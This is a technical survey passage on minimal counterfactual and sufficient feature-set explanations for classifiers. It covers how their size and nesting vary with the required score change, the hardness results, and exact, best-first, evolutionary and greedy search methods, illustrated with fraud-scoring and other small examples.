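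Bassan and colleagues prove a related result for sets of features that, if kept, preserve a classifier's outputs across all inputs. If the outputs must always stay the same, there is exactly one minimal set. If they need only stay the same with some lower average probability, then for certain functions of n features the number of minimal sets grows in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n. Their requirement is a probability rather than a score drop, but there too the number of minimal sets depends heavily on where the requirement is set.

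A limit on how far the inputs may move has a similar effect. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, keep the required change of class fixed and vary this limit. They show that raising the limit never makes a valid set invalid, but can make some inputs in an explanation unnecessary. In their counterexample, a classifier has two inputs, both equal to 1. The class changes if both inputs fall to 0.5, or if either one falls to 0. When each input may move by at most 0.5, the only explanation is the pair. Raising the limit to 1 makes each input an explanation on its own, and the pair no longer counts as an explanation because it is not minimal.

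The number of minimal sufficient sets, the sets of inputs that preserve the class when they stay fixed, can fall as the limit rises, although Huang and Marques-Silva also state that it never does. In their own counterexample, fixing either input is enough to preserve the class when the limit is 0.5, so there are two minimal sufficient sets. When the limit is 1, both inputs have to stay fixed, so there is only one.

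### The same question for features that stay fixed

Sufficient sets, by contrast, shrink as a user tolerates more change, because fewer features have to stay fixed. This happens in the bicycle-rental model of Audemard and colleagues.

Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) study this in *Beyond Explaining Predictions* for classifiers made of many decision trees. A sufficient set usually guarantees only that the class stays the same. Chagas and colleagues also require the model's confidence in the class to stay above a level the user chooses, whatever values the other features take.

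One of their examples is a small model that separates the iris species *setosa* from other irises, with lower scores meaning greater confidence in *setosa*. A flower with a petal width of 1.9 scores −5 or −3, depending on its petal length. If it scores −5, keeping only its petal width fixed guarantees a score of −3 or lower, which is at least 95.3% confidence. Guaranteeing a score of −5, or 99.3% confidence, requires keeping the petal length fixed too.

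No set of features can guarantee more confidence than the flower's own score of −5, because the flower itself has all the kept values. This limit corresponds to the largest achievable drop, beyond which no counterfactual explanation exists. In experiments on real datasets, Chagas and colleagues found that their explanations guaranteed more confidence than ordinary sufficient sets and were only modestly longer.

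Sufficient sets of this kind are simpler in that keeping an extra feature fixed can never break the guarantee, because it only narrows the range of inputs the guarantee has to cover. Replacing an extra feature, by contrast, can undo a score drop, as in the second function from Fernández-Loría and colleagues.

### What a reader would conclude from one regime

Replacing feature 3 lowers the fraud score by 20, while replacing either of two other features lowers it by only 11. For a required drop of 10, each of the three features is an explanation by itself, so an analyst at the bank who sees only the explanations for that drop might wrongly conclude that the three features matter equally.

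For a drop of 15, the smallest explanation is feature 3, the foreign location. Without the warning signs, the score would be 0 wherever the card was, but an analyst who sees only this explanation might conclude that the location produced the score and the warning signs were irrelevant. Seeing the other explanation, {1, 2}, would correct this mistake.

For a drop of 21, every pair of features is an explanation, so the explanations again don't distinguish between the features. The features still differ, because {1, 2} is the only pair that can produce a larger drop.

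Feature 3 affects the score even though the only explanation for a drop of 22 is {1, 2}. It accounts for the difference between a score of 2 and a score of 22. It doesn't affect the decision at a threshold of 1, because the score is at least 1 if either warning sign is present and 0 if neither is, whether or not the card is abroad. But if the bank also uses the score to decide which cases to investigate first, feature 3 may determine where this transaction comes in the queue.

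Two banks could use the same model and give the same customer different reasons for flagging the same transaction. One bank flags transactions that score at least 1, and its only explanation is the two warning signs. The other flags transactions that score at least 5, so the score must drop by more than 17 to clear this transaction. If the second bank gives customers only the smallest explanation, it will name the foreign location. Both explanations are correct, but a customer who compared them might think the second bank's model doesn't use the warning signs, when the banks differ only in their thresholds.

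## When does the set for a larger change contain the set for a smaller one?

The smallest explanations can be nested at every Δ only if they all come from one ranking of the features, so that a larger change adds features from the ranking without removing any. For every size j that k(Δ) takes, the first j features in the ranking must achieve G(j), the largest drop that any j features can achieve. The fraud example has no such ranking, because only feature 3 achieves G(1) and only features 1 and 2 together achieve G(2). Whether such a ranking exists depends on how the model combines its features.

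### Additive scores

In an additive model, each feature contributes an amount to the score that doesn't depend on the other features. Suppose a, b, c and d contribute 5, 3, 2 and 1, and a feature contributes nothing once it takes its replacement value. Replacing the top one, two, three or four features lowers the score by 5, 8, 10 or 11. No other set of the same size lowers it more, since swapping a feature for one further down the ranking can't increase the reduction. Adding features in ranked order until the reduction reaches Δ therefore always gives a smallest explanation.

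| Required change Δ | Explanation from the ranking | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | {a} | {b}, {c, d} |
| 5 | {a} | {b, c} |
| 8 | {a, b} | {a, c, d} |
| 10 | {a, b, c} | none |
| 11 | {a, b, c, d} | none |

The explanations from the ranking are nested, but the others need not be. For example, {b, c} explains a drop of 5 but is not part of any explanation for a drop of 8. An analyst can also miss the nesting when explanations tie in size. For a drop of 3, {b} is as small as {a}, so the analyst might report {b} for that drop and {a} for a drop of 5.

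Linear models are additive. If feature i has weight wᵢ, value xᵢ and replacement value rᵢ, its contribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), so the ranking of features by contribution depends on the instance and the replacement values as well as the weights. Ramon and colleagues note that Martens and Provost proved their search always finds a smallest explanation for a linear classifier. In *Incremental Submodular Maximization*, Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues (2026) credit Rado with the general observation that taking the largest remaining item is optimal when values add up.

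Some contributions may be negative. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe a loan applicant whose 8% interest rate is the sum of 11 points for a short credit history and −3 points for a low debt ratio. If a feature contributes nothing once it is replaced, replacing the credit history lowers the rate by 11 points, but replacing both features lowers it by only 8. No explanation for a drop therefore includes the debt ratio, and the ranking should include only features with positive contributions.

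A generalized additive model uses a curve for each feature instead of a weight. The ranking still works, and with fixed replacement values, computing it takes only one extra run of the model per feature. Other kinds of explanation may be harder to compute. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) challenges the assumption that the simple structure of these models makes explanations easy to compute.

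### Logistic models

A logistic model adds up contributions to the log-odds and converts the total to a probability. Higher log-odds always mean a higher probability, so the set of a given size that lowers the log-odds most also lowers the probability most, and the explanations are still nested.

However, because equal steps in probability are unequal steps in log-odds, k does not rise evenly. Suppose an instance has a probability of 0.98 and eight features that each contribute 0.5 to the log-odds:

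| Target probability | Drop in probability | Drop in log-odds | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 1.69 | 4 |
| 0.82 | 0.16 | 2.38 | 5 |
| 0.74 | 0.24 | 2.85 | 6 |
| 0.66 | 0.32 | 3.23 | 7 |
| 0.58 | 0.40 | 3.57 | 8 |

Changing the probability by eight percentage points requires four features, and each additional eight points requires one more. All eight features are identical, so this is not because the later ones are stronger.

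Testing the features one at a time would understate their combined effect. Replacing any one of them lowers the probability by about 1.3 percentage points, which adds up to about 10 points for all eight, but replacing all eight together lowers it by 51 points, to 0.47. The features interact on the probability scale even though they don't on the log-odds scale. This interaction can't break the nesting, because applying an increasing function to an additive score doesn't change the ranking.

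### Features with different costs

Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that the shortest explanation is not always the most useful. For example, a man warned that he is at high risk of a heart attack cannot act on being told that he would not have been warned if he were a woman. They therefore let the user assign a penalty to changing each feature, and their search favours sets that lower the score most per unit of penalty.

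Giving a feature infinite cost only removes it from the ranking, so explanations built from the remaining features are still nested. Unequal finite costs can break the nesting, even in an additive model. Suppose replacing a lowers the score by 10 and costs 4, while replacing either b or c lowers it by 6 and costs 3. The lowest-cost set that lowers the score by at least 10 is {a}, but the lowest-cost set that lowers it by at least 12 is {b, c}, which does not contain a.

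| Required change Δ | Cheapest explanations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 6 | {b}, {c} | 3 |
| above 6, up to 10 | {a} | 4 |
| above 10, up to 12 | {b, c} | 6 |
| above 12, up to 16 | {a, b}, {a, c} | 7 |
| above 16, up to 22 | {a, b, c} | 10 |

Even when features don't interact, the set for a larger change may not contain the set for a smaller one. Suppose that changing a lowers the score by 10 and has a weight of 4, while changing either b or c lowers it by 6 and has a weight of 3. The explanation with the lowest total weight is {a} for a drop of at least 10, but {b, c} for a drop of at least 12. Using {a, b} would lower the score by 16, more than necessary, with a total weight of 7 instead of 6. A search that starts with the largest drop per unit of weight would choose a first, at 2.5 points against 2 for the others, and would end up with a pair whose total weight is 7.

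Features can also have different penalties when nobody wants to change the inputs. If the features are sentences and the aim is to quote as few words as possible, each sentence's penalty is its length. The explanations stay nested if features with larger contributions never have larger penalties than features with smaller contributions, because the top-ranked features then have both the largest contributions and the smallest penalties.

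### Diminishing returns

A score drop has *diminishing returns*, or is *submodular*, if adding a feature to a set never increases the drop by more than adding the same feature to a subset of that set. This property does not guarantee nesting, even though it rules out features that have an effect only in combination.

Suppose a score consists of six points, 1 to 6. Replacing feature a removes points 1, 2, 3 and 4, replacing b removes 1, 2 and 5, and replacing c removes 3, 4 and 6. Each point can be removed only once, so returns diminish. The best single feature to replace is a, which removes four points. The best pair is b and c, which removes all six, while a with either of the others removes only five. This is because a removes two of the same points as b and two of the same points as c, while b and c have no points in common.

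The formula f = 2AB + 2AC + B + C gives these drops when A, B and C are 1 in the instance and 0 after replacement. The fraud example has the same form with different weights. Returns diminish for any positively weighted sum of products of such features, because replacing one factor makes a product 0, and replacing its other factors then has no further effect on that product.

Bienkowski and colleagues study how much a single ranking loses against the best set of each size. In the six-point example, the ranking a, b, c removes four points out of a possible four, then five out of six, then all six, so the best set does at most 1.2 times as well. They prove that when the drop never shrinks as the set grows and has diminishing returns, some ranking always stays within a factor of 1.373, so it reaches at least 72.8% of the best drop at every size. They also construct a case in which no ranking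 does better than a factor of 1.25. Adding whichever feature helps most at each step guarantees a factor of 1.582. Their method for the 1.373 bound needs the best set of every size as input, so it isn't generally a fast way to find a good ranking.

These factors compare the drops from sets of the same size, but the number of features needed for a given drop can differ by more. Suppose the best ten features lower a score by 100, and the first ten in a ranking lower it by 99. Diminishing returns guarantee only that adding at least one of the best ten would lower the score by a further 0.1 or more, so the ranking may need ten more features to reach 100.

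Some models with diminishing returns have a perfect ranking. *Incremental-Decremental Maximization* (Disser, Klimm and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Paes Leme which implies that one ranking is optimal at every size for *gross substitutes*, a class of submodular functions. The term comes from economics, where it describes a buyer who never gives up one good because another has become more expensive.

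A score that equals the lowest of several ratings belongs to this class. Suppose three ratings are all 10, and replacing a, b or c lowers the corresponding rating to 4, 7 or 8. The score drop of a set is then the largest drop among its members, so a is the best single feature, and adding b or c to it doesn't increase the drop. Now suppose the model adds to this score the lowest rating from a separate group, where replacing d or e gives a drop of 5 or 1. The best pair is a and d, with a total drop of 11, and it contains the best single feature.

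### Redundant features

When features are redundant, replacing one may have no effect until the others are replaced too, as in the earlier example where any one of three features keeps the score at 10. Likewise, if a score is the maximum of five features, each equal to 10 with a replacement value of 0, the minimum size jumps from zero to five as soon as any change is required. The explanations are nested because the set of all five features is the only nonempty one.

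If the five features are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 instead, replacing the largest lowers the score to 8, replacing the two largest lowers it to 6, and so on. Each required change has exactly one explanation, which contains the explanations for all smaller changes. The nesting is stronger than in the additive model, which also has explanations outside the ranking.

Nesting can fail when a redundant group appears alongside other features. Suppose a prompt states one fact in two sentences, a and b, and another fact in a single sentence, c. The score gains 10 points if a or b is present, and 4 points if c is present. For a drop of up to 4, the smallest explanation is {c}. Above 4 and up to 10, it is {a, b}, which does not contain c. Above 10, it is {a, b, c}. An analyst who asked only about a drop of 8 would miss c, although c is the only sentence whose removal alone lowers the score.

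This score drop has *increasing returns*, or is *supermodular*, because removing b adds nothing to the drop at first but adds 10 points once a has been removed. A ranking that starts with c lowers the score by 4 with two features, while the best pair lowers it by 10. A ranking that starts with a or b lowers the score by nothing with one feature, while c lowers it by 4. In such cases, no fixed factor limits how far a ranking can fall short of the best set. If the repeated fact were worth 1,000 points, the best pair would lower the score 250 times as much as any pair that includes c.

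*General Bounds for Incremental Maximization* (2017) shows that a ranking within a factor of 2.618 always exists for a wide class of problems, including some without diminishing returns. No method can guarantee a factor below 2.18 for the whole class. Disser and colleagues require every set to contain an element that can be removed without losing more than an equal share of the set's value. The set {a, b} doesn't meet this requirement, because removing either sentence loses all 10 points, and an equal share is 5.

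### Replacements that cancel out

A score drop is *monotone* if adding a feature to the set of replaced features never makes the drop smaller. With fixed replacement values, the drop may not be monotone. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two features agree and 0 when they differ. If the instance is (1, 1) and both replacement values are 0, replacing either feature alone lowers the output to 0, but replacing both returns it to 1.

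If the features may take any allowed value, a set's drop is the largest that any combination of values produces. Adding a feature then never makes the drop smaller, because the added feature can keep its old value. Even so, the set for a larger change may not contain the set for a smaller one. In the six-point example, 0 is already the value that lowers the score most for every feature, so allowing other values doesn't change the drops, and the best pair still excludes the best single feature.

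Monotonicity makes irreducibility easier to check. Every proper subset of E lies inside a set that is missing just one feature of E. If the drop is monotone and none of these sets reaches Δ, no proper subset does. For a set of ten features, ten checks are therefore enough, instead of one for each of its 1,022 non-empty proper subsets.

Without monotonicity, this shortcut can accept a set that contains unnecessary features, as in the earlier example of three interacting features. Fernández-Loría and colleagues avoid this mistake by checking every subset of each valid set their search finds. A set of five features has 32 subsets, but a set of thirty has more than a billion. For additive models, leaving out one feature at a time is enough, even when some contributions are negative, because the set stays valid without a feature that contributes negatively, which shows that the feature is unnecessary.

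Allowing any value reduces the number of checks but makes each one harder. A check with fixed replacements takes one run of the model, while a check with free values requires searching for a combination that produces the required change.

### One problem behind several kinds of explanation

Bassan and colleagues show how these properties affect the difficulty of finding a minimal set S with v(S) ≥ δ, a problem that covers both kinds of explanation they consider. For a *sufficient reason*, v(S) is the probability that the class stays the same when the features outside S take random values. For a *contrastive reason*, it is the probability that the class changes when the features in S take random values. Fixed replacement is the special case where the random draw always produces the same values.

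A *local* reason concerns one input, while a *global* reason uses the average of v over all inputs. One of their examples is a classifier that outputs 1 if at least one of two features is 1, with all four inputs equally likely. The probabilities that the class changes are as follows:

| Features that vary | Input (0, 1) | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| first | 0 | 1/4 |
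| second | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| both | 1/4 | 3/8 |

For the input (0, 1), the probability that the output changes is 1/2 when only the second feature varies and 1/4 when both do, because the first feature can then become 1 and keep the output at 1. The local value can therefore rise or fall as the set grows, but the global average never falls. The paper reports one minus these local values, which also rises and falls.

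When the features and the class are binary, a short proof shows that the global sufficient value never falls as more features are kept. Among inputs that share the values of the kept features, let p be the proportion in class 1. Two random inputs from this group have the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)². Keeping one more feature splits the group into two parts, which contain fractions P₁ and P₀ of the inputs and have class-1 proportions p₁ and p₀. The average probability of a match then rises by 2P₁P₀(p₁ − p₀)², which can't be negative. The global contrastive value of a set is one minus the global sufficient value of the remaining features, so it never falls as the set grows.

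If the features are also statistically independent, the global contrastive value has diminishing returns and the global sufficient value has increasing returns. In the table, the first feature to vary adds 1/4 to the average, and the second adds 1/8. Correlated features can break this pattern. Bassan and colleagues describe a classifier that copies feature 1, on data where feature 2 is correlated with feature 1. Keeping feature 2 raises the sufficient value by 0.08 when no other feature is kept, but by 0 when feature 1 is already kept, so the returns diminish instead of increasing.

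Monotonicity makes an irreducible global reason easy to find. We can start with all the features and remove them one at a time, keeping any whose removal would push v below δ. If the random values come from a finite dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that is quick to run. Finding a *smallest* global reason is harder, but if the features are independent, a greedy search finds a global reason whose size is within a bounded factor of the minimum.

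Local reasons have no such guarantee. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find an irreducible local reason for every neural network or every ensemble of decision trees. Under the same condition, no polynomial-time method can always find a contrastive reason whose size is within a fixed factor of the smallest. The proof for contrastive reasons uses a single replacement value for each feature, so it applies directly to explanations under fixed replacement.

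The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, which is NP-complete. If setting every variable to true satisfies the formula, the answer is yes. Otherwise, we build a neural network that outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The instance is all ones, and every replacement value is 0. Replacing a set of features then sets the corresponding variables to false, and every assignment corresponds to some set. A set that changes the output therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Allowing a larger set than necessary doesn't make the problem easier, because finding a valid set of any size would show that the formula has a solution.

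This difficulty arises when a network's score change is not monotone. When it is monotone, we can check whether any explanation exists by replacing all the features at once, and we can find an irreducible set by leaving features out one by one. The smallest set may still be hard to find. Koriche and colleagues report that finding the smallest sufficient set is hard even for monotone neural networks, in which raising an input never lowers the output. They know of one main positive result for sufficient sets that only have to preserve the class with a given probability, an approximate solution to a relaxed version of the problem for linear functions.

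## How are minimal sets found, at one threshold and at many?

An instance with n features has 2ⁿ feature sets, too many to test one by one unless n is small. Some methods test only the most promising sets. Others use the model's structure to prove that no smaller set would work.

### Best-first search

Martens and Provost wrote their search for documents, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues generalised it as the *evidence-based explainer*. It treats the model as a black box, but it needs the score as well as the decision. If a high score leads to the decision, as with a fraud flag, the search works as follows:

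1. Start a list that contains only the empty set, with the instance's own score.
2. Take the set with the lowest score off the list.
3. If replacing that set leaves the decision unchanged, form every set with one more feature. Score each of these and put it on the list, unless it contains an explanation that the search has already found.
4. If the decision changes, check every subset of the set and record the smallest one that also changes the decision. This is the pruning step.
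5. Return to step 2. Stop when the list is empty or after 30 rounds.

A round adds at most one set per feature. For the web page with 89 words, the search would therefore score fewer than 2,700 sets, not counting the pruning. (Goethals and colleagues have their own search for prompts, PCE-1.)

In the fraud example, the bank that flags every score of 1 or more would see these rounds:

| Round | Set taken off the list | Score | Flagged? | Sets added, with scores |
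|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 22 | yes | {1}: 11, {2}: 11, {3}: 2 |
| 2 | {3} | 2 | yes | {1, 3}: 1, {2, 3}: 1 |
| 3 | {1, 3} | 1 | yes | {1, 2, 3}: 0 |
| 4 | {1, 2, 3} | 0 | no | – |

Pruning then finds that {1, 2} also lowers the score to 0, so {1, 2} is the explanation. The search had not scored this pair because it could have reached it only from {1} or {2}, and both were still on the list with a score of 11. Without pruning, an analyst would report all three features and conclude that the foreign location was necessary, although it has no effect on the decision at this threshold.

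Searching at several thresholds without pruning would also make the minimal sets look nested when they are not. For required drops of 15, 21 and 22, the first valid sets found are {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Each contains the one before because the search builds every new set by adding a feature to an old one. Pruning reduces the last set to {1, 2}. It does not change {1, 3}, which is a valid explanation for a drop of 21, but {1, 2} also explains that drop, without feature 3. An analyst who stops at the first explanation for each threshold would miss this second explanation.

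Pruning also can't find a smaller explanation outside the set it starts from. Suppose a score gains 10 points if a or b is present and 2 points from each of five other features. Replacing a and b together lowers the score by 10, but replacing only one doesn't change it. The search therefore replaces the other five features one by one, which also lowers the score by 10. Those five form an irreducible set, so pruning can't shorten it. If the search continues, it finds {a, b} a few rounds later.

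Because the rounds are limited, a search can also fail even when an explanation exists. In *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019), an earlier version of Ramon and colleagues' comparison, the search reached its stopping limits without finding an explanation in a "non-negligible number of cases".

### Exact methods

For a linear model, the ranking by contribution from the previous section and its running total are enough to find a minimal set for every threshold at once.

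For other models, we can state the task as an optimisation problem. Let zᵢ be 1 if feature i takes its replacement value rᵢ, and 0 if it keeps its own value xᵢ. The problem is then to

minimise z₁ + … + zₙ, subject to f(x₁ + z₁(r₁ − x₁), …, xₙ + zₙ(rₙ − xₙ)) ≤ f(x) − Δ.

The minimum is k(Δ). Changing the threshold changes only the right-hand side of the constraint. The main difficulty is writing f in a form a solver can handle.

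One way to find minimal sets is to use logic. *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2022) represents a classifier with binary features as a set of clauses, each a list of conditions joined by "or". *Hard* clauses, which every solution must satisfy, describe the inputs that get the opposite decision. *Soft* clauses, which a solution may break, require each feature to keep its current value. The clauses can't all be satisfied together, because the instance did not get the opposite decision.

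A *minimal correction subset* is a set of soft clauses whose removal resolves the contradiction, while removing only some of them does not. Boumazouza and colleagues show that these subsets correspond exactly to the irreducible sets. A MaxSAT solver breaks as few soft clauses as possible, so it finds a smallest explanation.

The two banks from the fraud example need different hard clauses. Both use the soft clauses A₁, A₂ and A₃, since all three features are present.

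| Scores the bank flags | Hard clauses for "not flagged" | Minimal correction subsets | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | (not A₁), (not A₂) | {A₁, A₂} | {A₁, A₂} |
| 5 or more | (not A₁ or not A₃), (not A₂ or not A₃) | {A₃}, {A₁, A₂} | {A₃} |

Many models have no manageable translation into clauses. For these, Boumazouza and colleagues train a random forest to imitate the model near the instance, then translate the forest. The explanation is exact for the forest but may be wrong for the model. Running the model once is enough to check that the set is valid, but checking that it is irreducible takes more runs.

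Mixed-integer programming handles numerical scores more directly. It optimises a linear objective under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Vidal and Ferry reproduce a formulation by Parmentier and Vidal for ensembles of decision trees. In each tree, one unit of flow goes from the root to a leaf, and 0–1 variables force it to take a single path. Further constraints tie the branch taken at each split to the feature values, so that every path is consistent with the same input. The score is then a weighted sum over the leaves that the flow reaches. Parmentier and Vidal minimise a weighted distance from the original input, but the objective can instead be the number of replaced features.

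To prove that a set is smallest, the solver first lets the 0–1 variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve. If the smallest possible total in this relaxed problem is 2.3, for example, any valid set must contain at least three features. If the solver has already found a valid set of three, it can stop. Otherwise it fixes a variable at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the calculation for each case.

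A solver that only checks whether a solution exists can also be used to find the minimum. Vidal and Ferry describe a method called MACE that checks whether some counterfactual exists within a given distance and halves the range of possible distances after each check. If the distance is the number of features changed and there are 20 features, five checks are enough to find k(Δ), provided a valid set exists.

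An irreducible set is easier to find than a smallest one when features may take any value. Ignatiev and colleagues begin with every feature free to change. For each feature in turn, they use a solver to check whether the class could still change with that feature held at its original value. If so, they keep it fixed. After one solver call per feature, the features that remain free form an irreducible set.

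The tests covered 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. Finding one irreducible set took 0.8 seconds on average with ensembles of 50 shallow trees per class. Listing all the smallest sets, with every combination of new values that worked, reached the five-minute limit for 428 predictions. Where the listing finished, the number of combinations ranged from 1 to 17,697.

With fixed replacements, a single pass like this may leave unnecessary features, because removing one feature can make another that was kept earlier redundant. *Delta debugging*, a method for isolating the part of an input that crashes a program, keeps testing until no single element can be removed. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find sufficient sets of internal units in image models. It tries to discard large groups of units first and splits them when they can't be discarded whole.

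In Khadka and colleagues' example with eight units, of which two are needed, the second test discards four units at once. The procedure takes eleven tests, so it has no advantage over removing units one by one when there are so few. For M interacting units, they put the number of tests between the order of M log M and M². The result may still contain a smaller sufficient set, since the method tests only some of the groups of units that could be removed together.

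### What makes the problem hard

A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which is the conjecture that P ≠ NP. With fixed replacement values, the difficulty depends on the task and on whether the score drop is monotone:

| Task | Monotone score drop | Any neural network |
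|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a valid set exists | one model run | NP-hard |
| Find an irreducible set | at most n more runs | NP-hard |
| Find a smallest set | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The previous section gave the reasons for all but the lower left entry, which follows from *set cover*. Set cover is the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a given collection so that together they contain every point on a list. The earlier six-point example is a small case, because each feature removes certain points from the score and the largest possible drop requires removing all of them. Any set-cover problem can be written as a model of this kind. Since set cover is NP-hard, finding the smallest explanation is also NP-hard, even when finding an irreducible one is easy.

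Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare how hard it is, for different types of classifier, to decide whether changing at most k binary features can change the class. This problem can be solved in polynomial time for linear classifiers and decision trees, but it is NP-complete for neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs.

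A single tree is easy because we can examine its leaves one at a time. For each leaf, we count how many features would have to change for the instance to reach it. The smallest count among leaves with a low enough output is k(Δ), so one pass over the leaves gives the answer for every threshold. In Marques-Silva's regression tree, reaching outputs of 0, 2.25 and 4.5 takes one, two and three changes, respectively. This method doesn't work for an ensemble because its trees share features, so the leaves chosen from different trees have to be compatible.

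*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys such results and reports that the problem is hard for most other models, including tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour classifiers. It lists monotonic classifiers as an exception because one counterfactual can be found for them in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, this polynomial-time result can apply only to irreducible sets, because the set-cover models above are also monotonic.

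Approximation may be no easier. Artelt and colleagues study Wachter and colleagues' weighted sum of squared error and cost, for models with binary inputs. They prove that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best, for any polynomial p, where n is the size of the model. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer. If the cost is the number of changed features, the costs of two valid sets differ at most by a factor of the number of features. A gap this large must therefore come from missing the target, so the hard part is finding any valid set, as in the previous section's proof.

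These results concern the worst case and can't be used to predict how long a particular instance will take. Vidal and Ferry report that mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. Each explanation for Ignatiev and colleagues' neural networks took 0.3 seconds on average, but the networks had only 24 hidden units.

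### Every threshold from one enumeration

A set's score drop g(S) doesn't depend on Δ, so if we score every set once and keep the results, we can find the minimal sets for any threshold without running the model again. The best drop for each size, G(j), gives k(Δ), and comparing each set's drop with those of its proper subsets gives the range of Δ for which it is minimal.

In the fraud example, eight scores are enough to produce the table of four regimes, with no further model runs. If we work upwards from the smallest sets, we only need to compare each set with the results for the sets with one feature fewer. For 20 features, this takes about ten million comparisons, which a computer can do in seconds.

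Running the model takes most of the time. Twenty features have 1,048,576 sets, and testing them all would take about 17 minutes with a model that handles 1,000 inputs a second, but 12 days with one that takes a second per input.

With more features, we can limit the search to small sets. For 50 features, there are 50 sets of one, 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Testing all 20,875 sets at one per second takes under six hours. This finds every explanation of up to three features and the exact range of Δ for each. It also gives k(Δ) exactly up to G(3). Above G(3), we know only that an explanation would need at least four features.

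An exact solver can cover all thresholds without scoring every set, because k(Δ) changes only at a few values. We first find the smallest set that achieves any drop, then the largest drop that a set of that size can achieve. We then set the required change just above that drop and repeat both steps until there is no solution. In the fraud example, the solver finds one feature and a drop of 20, then two features and a drop of 22, and then no solution, so five calls give k(Δ) for every Δ.

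Even the best-first search gives some information about other thresholds if we save the scores. If a set of j features gives a drop of d, then k(Δ) is at most j for every Δ up to d. The search at a threshold of 1 scored {3} before it found {1, 2}, so the saved scores already show that one feature is enough for a drop of 20.

### Trade-offs between size and output

The pairs from the solver, one feature for a drop of 20 and two for 22, form a *Pareto front*, meaning that no other set does at least as well as either pair on both size and drop and better on one. The set {1, 3} is not on the front because {1, 2} has the same size and a larger drop. The front contains the same information as k(Δ), since each point gives the largest change that a given number of features can achieve.

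Some methods look for a whole front of counterfactual points. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025), in *counterfactuals*, a paper about an R package of that name, describe one called MOC. It minimises four quantities together:

- the distance between the new prediction and a target interval, which is zero inside the interval;
- the distance between the new input and the original;
- the number of changed features;
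- the distance between the new input and its nearest neighbours in the training data, as a measure of plausibility.

MOC uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with a population of altered inputs, combines and mutates them over many generations, and randomly resets some features to their original values to keep the number of changes low. It returns the inputs that are Pareto-optimal among those it found.

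To estimate k(Δ) from this, an analyst would have to set the target beyond any output of interest, because MOC doesn't reward going further into the target interval. The analyst could then find the fewest changed features for each output reached. These counts are only upper bounds on the true minimum with free values, because a genetic algorithm can miss better solutions.

Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, object that Pareto methods keep candidates that no user would accept. An input with one changed feature can stay in the population for generations even if its prediction is far from the target, because no other candidate changes as few features. Their algorithm instead ranks the objectives. It first compares two candidates on whether they reach the target, and considers the next objective only if they differ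 by less than a small tolerance.

In 15 combinations of model and dataset, their method did clearly better than MOC at reaching the target and about equally well on the other three objectives. That helps someone who wants to reverse one decision. But candidates that miss the target are useful for comparing thresholds, since they may be the smallest explanations for smaller changes.

A Pareto front can also exclude the model's output from its objectives. *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) requires every counterfactual to reach the same decision threshold, and trades off objectives such as the average size of the changes, the largest change and the number of changed features. Its front therefore covers only that threshold.

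Their search technique could still help with a sweep. P2CE tries changes one feature at a time and abandons a branch when its changes are already no better than those of a known solution, or when no further change could reach the threshold. An earlier method, MAPOCAM, could calculate the best reachable score only for monotonic models and tree ensembles. P2CE estimates it for any model from SHAP values, which divide a prediction into one contribution per feature. It adds the contributions of the features it has already settled to the largest contribution each remaining feature might make. Because these maxima are estimates, the search could abandon a branch that contains a solution. P2CE also uses an outlier detector to reject combinations of values that are unusual in the data.

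### Deletion curves and greedy search

A *deletion curve* takes much less computation. We rank the features, replace them one after another in that order, and record the score after each step. Each point corresponds to an actual set of replaced features, so the number replaced when the drop first reaches at least Δ is an upper bound on k(Δ). For n features, the whole curve takes n model runs after the ranking.

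The ranking often comes from importance weights. In the fraud example, Fernández-Loría and colleagues calculate Shapley values of 6, 6 and 10 for features 1, 2 and 3. Replacing the features cumulatively in the order 3, 1, 2 lowers the score by a total of 20, then 21, then 22. The curve gives the right minimum size for drops of up to 21, but it gives three features for a drop of 22, when {1, 2} is enough. Each set along a deletion curve contains the previous one, so the curve can never show that a feature has dropped out of the explanation.

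In the earlier version of their comparison, Ramon and colleagues test this idea with two algorithms, LIME-C and SHAP-C. Each uses a different importance method to rank features, then removes them in that order until the class changes. The researchers describe the resulting explanations as reasonable but not always optimal.

A greedy search re-ranks the remaining features after each replacement, then replaces the one that lowers the score most. For 50 features, this takes at most 1,275 model runs. If the drop in score is monotone and submodular, there is a proven limit on how much larger the resulting set can be than the smallest one.

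The theorem comes from Wolsey (1982), in *An analysis of the greedy algorithm for the submodular set covering problem*. If all drops are whole numbers and the largest drop from a single feature is α, the greedy set has at most

k(Δ) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/α)

features. The sum in brackets is at most 1 + ln α. *Submodular Cost Submodular Cover with an Approximate Oracle* (2019) gives the factor as ln α, which can't be right, because it would be zero when α = 1.

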